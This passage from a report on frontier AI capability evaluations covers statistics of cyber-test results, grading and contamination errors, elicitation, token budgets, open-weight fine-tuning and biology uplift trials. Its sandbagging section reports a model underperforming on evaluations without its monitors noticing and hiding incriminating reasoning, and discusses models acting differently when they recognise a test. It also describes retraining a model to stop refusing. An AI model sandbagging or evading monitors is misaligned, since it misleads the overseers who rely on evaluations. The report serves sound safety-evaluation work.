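Pr(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs succeed. A 95% confidence interval contains the values of p that fit the observed result reasonably well. Its lower end is the value of p at which k or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the value at which k or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval.

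For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval runs from about 7% to about 65%. A model that succeeded only 7% of the time would still succeed three or more times in about one of every 40 sets of ten runs. The table gives the intervals for AISI's results and for two hypothetical tests with the same success rates but ten times as many runs.

| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version: 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
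| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint: 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| Imaginary test: 30 of 100 | 30% | 21–40% |
| Imaginary test: 60 of 100 | 60% | 50–70% |

Many textbooks use a simpler formula for the interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). It works well for large samples but badly for small ones. For 3 successes in 10 attempts it gives 2–58%, and for 0 in 10 it gives 0–0%, which wrongly implies that ten failures prove the model can never succeed.

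The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap from 26% to 65%. Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically clear, so the versions need to be compared directly. Together they succeeded in nine of 20 runs, with ten runs each. Fisher's exact test counts the ways those nine successes could be divided between the versions. It shows that if the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. Researchers conventionally want that figure to be below 5% before they call a difference clear. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

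The newer version may well still be stronger. It finished AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier version had never finished it. That comparison is also weak, because even if the earlier version had failed ten times out of ten, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 21% of the time. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, also distinguishes between an "early" version of Mythos Preview and a "much stronger" April version, partly on the basis of other benchmarks. The results on The Last Ones are consistent with either a large improvement or none, so they need support from other tests.

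Reports of a race between companies need the same caution. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI's later post gives GPT-5.5 three successes as well. Neither count shows that the models are equally good, since the interval for 2 successes in 10 runs is about 3% to 56%. One model could be several times as reliable as the other, and ten runs might not show it.

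Small gaps on capture-the-flag tasks are also hard to interpret. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. AISI had earlier put Mythos Preview at 73%. The gap between Mythos Preview's two scores is larger than the gap between the two models, perhaps because the tasks, the settings or the version of the model had changed.

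### Showing that a model cannot do something

For a safety decision, a failure is often the more useful result. Suppose a model never finishes The Last Ones in n runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that still leaves at least a 5% chance of n failures. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

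After ten failures, the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, and the exact calculation gives 26%. A developer that reported "the model failed every time" after ten runs could therefore be describing a model that succeeds one time in four. A hundred failures lower the bound to 3%, and ruling out a success rate of 1% takes about 300 runs, all failures. If the model succeeds once, the evaluators need about 470 runs in total to rule it out.

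Running a realistic test this many times quickly becomes expensive. AISI allowed each run on its simulated networks up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. At that limit, 300 runs on one network would use 30 billion tokens. Developers can much more easily run 300 attempts at a short question, so their strongest evidence against rare successes comes from the tests that least resemble an attack. Rare successes still matter because an attacker can try many times.

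A bound on a model's success rate on one network also applies only to that network. If a model failed all of 300 runs on The Last Ones, AISI would have strong evidence that it rarely succeeds on that network of about 20 hosts, but would learn little about how it would do against a hospital with different software. AISI had two networks, and evaluators need many different ones to estimate how a model does on networks in general.

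AISI uses resampling to estimate the margin of error for results on its shorter cyber tasks. It draws tasks at random from its list, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and then draws runs at random within each chosen task. It does this 1,000 times, recalculating the result each time, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. This accounts for luck in the choice of tasks as well as luck within a run, provided the tasks on the list resemble the ones AISI wants to know about.

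### Errors that more runs do not cure

A model's training data may include test questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can truly solve half the questions on a 100-question test but has also memorised the answers to 20 of the 100. It will score about 60%, from the 20 memorised answers and half of the other 80. Running the test 1,000 times will give a very precise estimate of 60%, but the model's true ability will still be 50%. Evaluators can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same difficulty and seeing whether the score drops. They can also keep the test private, but then outsiders can't check the quality of the questions.

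Faulty grading produces a similar error. Multiple-choice tests need only a correct answer key, but open-ended answers need a judge, and developers often use another AI model because experts are slow and expensive. Suppose this grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A model that should score 90% will score 73%, and one that should score 10% will score 17%. The stronger model will look safer than it is, and if the indicative threshold is 80%, its score will stay below it.

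*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons to worry about grading. Researchers have found that automated graders can recognise models from their own family and mark them more generously. Rigid rubrics can fail a good answer for using different units. Models' scores on several older biology question sets levelled off well below 100%, which suggests some of the official answers are wrong.

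Many tests also contain related questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. If five questions concern the same laboratory procedure, a single error about the procedure may cause a model to get all five wrong. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent questions as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r), where n is the total number of questions, m is the number in each group and r is the correlation between answers within a group. With 100 questions in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 33, and the margin of error around a score of 50% grows from about 10 percentage points to 17. Reducing that margin substantially requires questions about new procedures.

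The 32 steps of The Last Ones are an extreme example, because a model that cannot get past step 16 is never properly tested on step 17. Ten runs therefore amount to far fewer than 320 independent tests. The average number of steps completed is still useful, since it separates a model that nearly finished from one that failed at once, but evaluators shouldn't calculate a margin of error as if each step were a separate question.

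A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to measure how capable they are. AISI had six cyber tasks that it estimated would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under that limit, and the sixth every time without it. AISI could not tell from these results how much harder a task would have to be before either model started to fail.

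Six tasks are also too few for a perfect score to show that the model is reliable. If AISI had picked them at random from all long cyber tasks, a model that failed 39% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of passing all six. Saturation can also hide a gap between models. According to Epoch AI, many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, so the two models looked similar even though Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

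A test that is too easy for the strongest models can still help assess weaker ones. UK AISI and its US government counterpart, CAISI, used The Last Ones to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to be released for anyone to download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the latest frontier models.

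The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out laboratory work, the hardest part of the novice's task. In SecureBio's format, o3 scored 44%, about twice the experts' 21.1%, though the comparison is rough because the experts' score covers only the questions without images. These scores measure written advice, and more questions of the same kind would only measure it more precisely. SecureBio also left out explicitly hazardous material, which widens the gap between the test and the novice's task a little further. A separate Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons, but it also tests only what a model knows.

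AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the tests don't penalize the model for actions that would trigger a security alert. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's first three successes that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defenders to future tests.

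Failures can mislead in the same way. AISI designed Cooling Tower to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that run industrial machinery. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the test, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

### What outsiders need to know

Readers could calculate the intervals for The Last Ones because AISI published the numbers of successes and runs. A figure of "30%" alone could mean 3 successes in 10 runs or 300 in 1,000. To calculate an interval for the 73% on expert tasks, readers would also need the number of tasks and the model's results on each.

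STREAM is a proposed standard for what developers should disclose, so far only for question-based tests of chemical and biological capability. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, which fall into six groups:

- **Relevance:** the threat model behind the test, the scores that would count for or against a dangerous capability, and an example question with its answer.
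- **Construction and grading:** the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key, and how well graders agreed with one another or with experts.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on during testing, and the prompts, tools and computing budget.
- **Performance:** average or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
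- **Baseline:** how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, and how they scored.
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, the results that would have changed it, predictions for later models, the time allowed for reviewing the results, and any notable disagreement.

The developer has to put all of this in one document, so a human baseline that appears only in the test's original paper does not count. The exact version matters because companies sometimes give several versions the same name, as with Mythos Preview. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as AISI, and publish that body's statement about it.

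STREAM also asks developers to say whether they chose their cutoffs before running the test. In one of its invented examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score will count only as weak evidence that it has the skill, and will lead to more testing.

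A developer could satisfy every criterion in the standard by fully describing a useless test, so meeting the standard does not mean that the test is good or the model is safe. But the description would give readers enough information to see that the test was useless.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to audit three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because the reports were among the most detailed available. At least one company fully met eight of the 23 criteria for at least one test, and at least one partly met another eight. No company met the remaining seven. Disclosure also varied within a single report. For o3, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.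 Google DeepMind's highest count for any test was 5 of 19.

Google DeepMind reported margins of error for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Google DeepMind's own chart compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it had reached expert level. Even the corrected chart makes Gemini look better on virology than it should, because the experts answered the questions in a harder format than Gemini did.

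None of the three reports included an example question. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall or planning. With so few questions, the margin of error around a score of 50% would be about 17 percentage points. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed, which would show how hard the test is without revealing the other questions.

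All three companies also failed to state concretely which results would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but not how it would combine the results if only some exceeded their thresholds. OpenAI had indicative thresholds but did not publish them. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may want to weigh the evidence as a whole, and ask only that they publish an indicative set of results that would have signalled a substantially higher risk.

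All three auditors had helped write the standard they applied, and they say reasonable people could disagree with some of their ratings. For most tests, two of them rated the disclosure separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object before publication. The audit covered only three reports, all from 2025, and the auditors thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

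They also found no report that described in full how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model. Companies may have commercial or security reasons for keeping some of these details private. But without them, outsiders who see a low score can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers used poor prompts and too small a budget.

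## Finding the most a model can do

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's model gpt-oss scored 0% on a set of long questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer. OpenAI researchers then trained a copy to stop refusing and to search the web. The copy scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. Anyone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model knew nothing dangerous.

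A low score can come from a clumsy prompt, a missing tool, or a limit that ended the run just before the model would have succeeded, all of which are harder to spot in a transcript than a refusal. This is one more reason to treat the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, as OpenAI does. The company says it also watches for new techniques and reassesses its tests when needed.

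### Testing as the attacker would

How hard evaluators should try to bring out a model's abilities depends on whom they are worried about. A novice with a monthly subscription can't get as much out of a model as a government hacking team can, and neither can retrain a model that stays on the developer's servers.

Evaluators usually start with a version of the model that almost never refuses, as a stand-in for a jailbroken one. This probably slightly overstates the help an attacker would get, because a jailbreak may not work on every question. Wallace and colleagues used a non-refusing version of OpenAI's o3 for their biology tests. For cybersecurity they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

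The evaluator also chooses the prompt, which can include a few solved examples or ask the model to reason step by step. A novice might not think of either technique but could copy prompts that others have shared, so it makes sense to use good prompts whatever kind of attacker the evaluation represents.

Tools and scaffolds matter more for some tasks than for others. Much of the improvement in gpt-oss's biology scores came from web browsing, but browsing hardly helped it with cybersecurity. Even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Containment is now part of the procedure too, because models with tools can act outside the test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes how models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems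 during tests in 2026.

### What cheap improvements are worth

Better prompts and tools are hard to compare because they raise scores on different tests by different amounts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts them on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the computing used to train the unimproved model for it to match the improved model's score.

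Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Asking a model to think step by step was worth a more than ninefold increase on many tests and needed no training. Where an improvement did need fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The survey quotes an estimate of $50 million for the computing behind GPT-4. Fine-tuning at 1% of that would cost $500,000, which many more organisations could afford than the very few able to train such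 a model.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also often narrow. For example, a calculator helps a model with little besides arithmetic. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models, so an attacker can't gain more by adding them again.

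An experiment on GPT-4, published in March 2024, suggests how much evaluators can improve a model's performance after its developer has trained it to follow instructions and use tools. The evaluators gave several agents built on GPT-4 the same 195 tasks, most of them moderately easy. With a simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI had trained in this way succeeded on 30%. The evaluators then improved the prompts and tools, and added a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but an eight-point gain on that set of tasks could have been luck.

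The evaluators could not retrain GPT-4 freely and left out many known techniques, so this result does not establish eight points as a general ceiling. They also found that two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than their own simple one with the same model. A developer that tried only one of those two would have underestimated GPT-4 with no sign of the error.

### How long to let a model run

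Most evaluators limit the number of tokens or actions in a test. Until late 2025 the limit rarely mattered in cybersecurity, because models lost track of what they had done and extra tokens mostly led to more confusion. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the AI security company Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

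About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per run. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500, which is little for a company that spends many millions on training. But the cost grows quickly if evaluators also want hundreds of runs per task to rule out rare successes.

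In a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same holds outside cybersecurity. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, ten times on each task in five public benchmarks. The models could summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up, and could submit new answers almost without limit. They received feedback on whether each answer was correct in half of the runs, and only confirmation that it had been saved in the other half.

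The table shows how much the average score rose when the researchers increased the budget from the top of the usual range to their own limit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Expanded budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
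| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Performance on the two software benchmarks improved little, partly because their budgets hardly grew. TerminalBench got 1.4 times its usual budget, while Humanity's Last Exam got 78 times. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

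HealthBench is an exception, since a computing budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying an exploit. A model that gives medical advice gets no such feedback. Advice on laboratory work is similar, so the novice's tests in biology may depend less on the budget than tests of hacking do. Consistent with this, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss's scores on biology questions did not improve when they had it answer many times and took the most common answer.

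A small token budget can make a model look much less capable on long tasks than it is. Researchers often describe a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours at an 80% success rate with 2.5 million tokens, and the same models had a horizon of about 14 hours with 50 million. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

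The right budget for a test depends on how much the attacker could spend. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and results at low budgets about people with little money. A developer can cover both by publishing the score at every budget up to its limit. Token prices also fall over time, so a criminal group may later be able to afford a run that only a government would pay for this year.

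### One success in many tries

An attacker who can try again needs the model to succeed only once. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent try, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and about a 92% chance in 50. An attacker with a few hours to keep retrying may therefore still find the model useful.

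This arithmetic applies only if the attacker can recognise success. Someone who tries to break into a computer knows at once whether an attempt worked. But a novice who has 50 suggestions for rescuing a failed cell culture doesn't know which to follow, and a suggestion picked at random is still right only 5% of the time. Testing each one in the laboratory might take weeks and use up scarce materials.

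Even an imperfect checker can help a lot. Suppose the novice has a second model that approves 90% of right suggestions and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 suggestions, five are right, and the checker approves four or five of those along with nine or ten wrong ones. An approved suggestion is then right about 32% of the time, roughly six times as often as a random one. In mathematics, Davidson and colleagues found that having a checker choose among 100 candidate solutions improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would.

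McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models gain from learning whether their answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether each submission was correct and 8.3 points when they did not. Even the lower figure reflects lenient scoring, because the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, including ones the model later abandoned. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

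The formula also gives wrong results when evaluators apply it to an average over many tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of the tasks in a test and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that it will solve 92% of the tasks within 50 tries. In fact it will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% in total. Evaluators should work out the chance of success for each task separately, or run the extra tries and count the tasks solved.

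Many short runs can't always replace a long one. With 50 million tokens, an attacker could make one long run or 25 runs of 2 million. If each short run independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 72%. But on The Last Ones, all the short runs would fail because 2 million tokens is far too few to finish. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model has to build on its own earlier work.

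Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many when searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably alert the defenders.

### When the attacker has the weights

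If a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can retrain the model, and the developer can't withdraw it. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to include fine-tuning in its tests when it plans such a release. It had a chance to show what this testing involves with gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialised data and spend at least $1 million on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They gave this attacker OpenAI's own training methods. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it worse at general science questions.

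For biology, they trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and to answer questions from a mixture of public and private datasets. It did worst in early experiments at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag tasks and kept the professional-level tasks for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained solutions.

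The biology training worked better than the cybersecurity training. The retrained model scored slightly above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. It scored about the same as o3 on a group of outside tests from SecureBio. It could not match experts at finding errors in protocols, even with extra training aimed at that skill. In cybersecurity, the improvement was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. None of the models finished any of the simulated networks without hints.

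OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so a model that did no better than o3 should also be below it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group accepted this reasoning and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area, even after fine-tuning, and OpenAI released it.

The study is about as thorough a worst-case test as a developer has published, but its estimate applies only to August 2025. Wallace and colleagues list several things an attacker might do better. Their scaffolds were simple, their training data contained no real zero-day exploits, and they did not put back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had originally filtered out. Other people can add the missing data, and scaffolds developed after 2025 will work on the 2025 weights. Because the study uses o3 as a comparison, any error in OpenAI's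 judgement of o3 also affects the result.

OpenAI also took into account how gpt-oss compared with models that anyone could already download. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model matched or nearly matched the score of gpt-oss without its browser. The researchers did not retrain the other models, so they probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of comparison alone, because many small improvements could add up and take open models past the High threshold.

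### When a model does badly on purpose

All of these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. Suppose a model can do a task half of the time but deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test. After 300 failures, the rule of three would put its success rate below 1%. Its score would also stay flat as the budget grew, as it would if the model had reached its limit. Statisticians would call this a validity problem, because the test no longer measures what the model can do.

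OpenAI's definition of sandbagging covers both the ability and the tendency to do this. There is now evidence of the ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, reports that when the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model could underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning.

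Given these findings, evaluators can no longer treat a clean-looking transcript as good evidence that a model like Astra did its best. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. The findings do not show that Astra underperforms on its own initiative. OpenAI had instructed it to avoid the monitors, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

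Fine-tuning is one possible remedy, because it rewards the model for succeeding, whatever it was inclined to do before. Retraining gpt-oss, for example, brought back answers that OpenAI had trained it to withhold. That was a mild case, in which the refusals were obvious. If a model gave plausible wrong answers instead, evaluators would not know that it had better answers to recover.

Retraining needs tasks with answers that evaluators can grade, and reinforcement learning needs the model to succeed occasionally, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. If the score jumps after a little training, the first score probably understated the model's ability, although some of the gain may be new learning. If the score doesn't change, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have failed to bring it out.

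A model that could tell tests apart from ordinary use could behave differently in them without being instructed to. Many tests are easy to recognise in principle, because they involve searching for a file that contains a "flag", which real intruders don't do, or take place on simulated corporate networks with no employees. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily fail it on purpose, and might just as well behave better than usual.

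Evaluators can check whether a model performs differently when it recognises a test by giving it two equally difficult versions of the same task, one obviously artificial and one realistic. A large gap between the scores would be a warning that it does. A small gap would not rule this out, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests, or neither.

OpenAI's framework doesn't explain how to calculate the conservative upper bound that OpenAI would use if it couldn't overcome sandbagging. One option would be to use the model's results on harmless tasks that need the same skills, where it is presumably less likely to sandbag. For instance, if a model expertly troubleshoots the growth of brewer's yeast but fails on similar questions about a pathogen, it may be sandbagging, and evaluators could assume that it is equally good at both.

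### How much margin, and when to stop

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers keep a safety buffer by applying safeguards at capability levels somewhat below those that look dangerous. The buffer allows for later improvements to a model the developer has already tested. Google DeepMind makes a separate allowance for progress between assessments, and a developer could combine the two.

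Suppose a cyber test has an indicative threshold of 70%, and a model scores 52% with 50 million tokens per run. Its score is still rising by 6 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, and the developer expects attackers to be able to afford ten times as many before it next reassesses the model. The developer therefore adds 6 points for extra tokens, 8 for better scaffolds (the gain in the GPT-4 experiment) and 5 for chance. The total is 71%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the threshold.

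Adding up every allowance is pessimistic, since they are unlikely to all be needed at once. The allowance for scaffolds is also little better than a guess, because it comes from an older model and easier tasks. But the calculation makes the guess explicit, so other people can dispute it. If the developer thinks 8 points is too many, it has to give a reason and a different number.

The margin should also depend on how long it has to last. A developer can withdraw a hosted model or strengthen its safeguards when someone publishes a better scaffold, so the margin needs to cover only the improvements made before the next reassessment. Published weights stay available indefinitely, so the margin for gpt-oss would have to cover every technique people invent while the model is still worth using.

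Further elicitation is pointless once a model is clearly over the threshold, because the developer already knows which safeguards the model needs. A developer can also skip elicitation by assuming that the model is over the threshold and applying those safeguards, as OpenAI says it has sometimes done. Deciding when to stop is difficult only when the developer wants to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

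One sign that it can stop is that more computing no longer helps. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half the budget, and convert the difference into a rate per tenfold increase:

rate = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

They describe the remaining growth as weak if the score rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in the budget. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means a rise of less than about 0.3 points over the second half of the budget. By this rule, none of the ten models AISI tested on its 71 capture-the-flag tasks had levelled off at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, two of five models had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get any further, and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

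The rule is strict, but it can still classify a model as flat when its success rate is rising. AISI ran each of the 71 tasks five times, for 355 runs per model, so 0.3 points corresponds to about one run. A model whose true rate was 2 points per tenfold increase, twice the cutoff, would still show one late success or none about 37% of the time, and the rule would count it as flat. Evaluators who want to rely on a plateau need many more runs near the end of the budget. AISI has released a tool called optstop that helps by running more tests where the results are uncertain and stopping where the estimates are precise or stable.

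Irregular suggests a different guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that would fail anyway. AISI and Irregular recommend finding the budget at which it is lowest. Suppose a run costs $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens and succeeds 30% of the time, while a run with a limit of 200 million costs $40 and succeeds 40% of the time. The cost per success is about $33 at the lower limit and $100 at the higher one.

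A criminal group watching its expenses would probably choose the lower limit, and so would evaluators who followed this advice. But a government determined to get into one particular network would gladly pay $100. Testing only at the budget with the lowest cost per success therefore underestimates what the model can do for that attacker.

Other methods may also still get more from a model when adding computing no longer does. Wallace and colleagues handled this well in cybersecurity. When reinforcement learning barely helped, they trained gpt-oss on successful runs from a stronger model, and then tried having it choose the best of several possible actions at each step. No method added more than four points. They also read the failed runs and found that the model misjudged how long commands would take, ignored hints, and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

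That is better evidence than a flat curve, because it explains why the model failed and shows what might change the result. A scaffold could keep track of time and send the model back to a promising approach, and Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which more elaborate scaffolds improved performance. Before concluding that a model is below the threshold, a developer should try to fix the failures it finds in the transcripts, and ask a second team that has not seen the first team's methods to do the same.

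## Measuring how much a model helps people do harm

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns what a novice can do with a model's help, which tests of the model's own abilities don't measure, however thoroughly evaluators elicit them. Researchers measure that help with an uplift trial, in which they give the model to some people but not to others and compare how well they do. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* made an early proposal of this kind, calling for repeated experiments on how much faster people could produce harm with a model than with a search engine.

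Such trials matter more now that cheaper tests have stopped being informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, after mostly scoring below human experts in early 2023.

### How a controlled trial works

In the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. These novices worked alone for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

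An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with access to AI models and 76 to a control group. If participants had chosen their own group, the most motivated or skilled might have picked the models, and researchers couldn't have separated the effect of motivation or skill from the effect of the models. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and researchers can calculate how large those are likely to be.

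The control group had ordinary resources, such as search engines, textbooks, scientific databases and videos. The researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries above search results. The other group had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The researchers chose safe proxy tasks that used harmless materials and did not fit together into anything dangerous. Participants submitted their samples under code names, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups, so the staff who graded them did not know whose they were. But participants knew whether they had a chatbot, which may have affected how hard they tried.

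Before starting, Hong and colleagues also publicly registered their main measure of success and the difference they expected to find. Without such a plan, a researcher with dozens of results can pick out one that looks impressive. Researchers also use the expected difference to work out how many people the trial needs. The same design is used to study whether AI makes programmers faster.

Once the results are in, there are several ways to express the help. If a share p₁ of the control group succeeds and a share p₂ of the group with the model does, then

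absolute uplift = p₂ − p₁

relative uplift = p₂ / p₁

Researchers can calculate absolute and relative uplift from average scores as well as from success rates, but an average may not show whether anyone has reached the minimum competence an attack requires. Suppose people without a model write plans that score 4 out of 10 on average, people with it score 6, and a plan works only if it scores at least 8. The absolute uplift is two points and the relative uplift is 1.5, but there may still be no workable plan in either group. If the model instead raised one person in ten from 7 to 8 and did not help the others, the average would rise by only 0.1, but that person could now carry out the attack.

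### Trials of written plans

Six weeks after publishing a blank template scorecard, OpenAI reported results from an uplift trial. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, one for each stage of the path to a biological attack. Each task concerned a different agent so that no participant's answers would form a usable plan.

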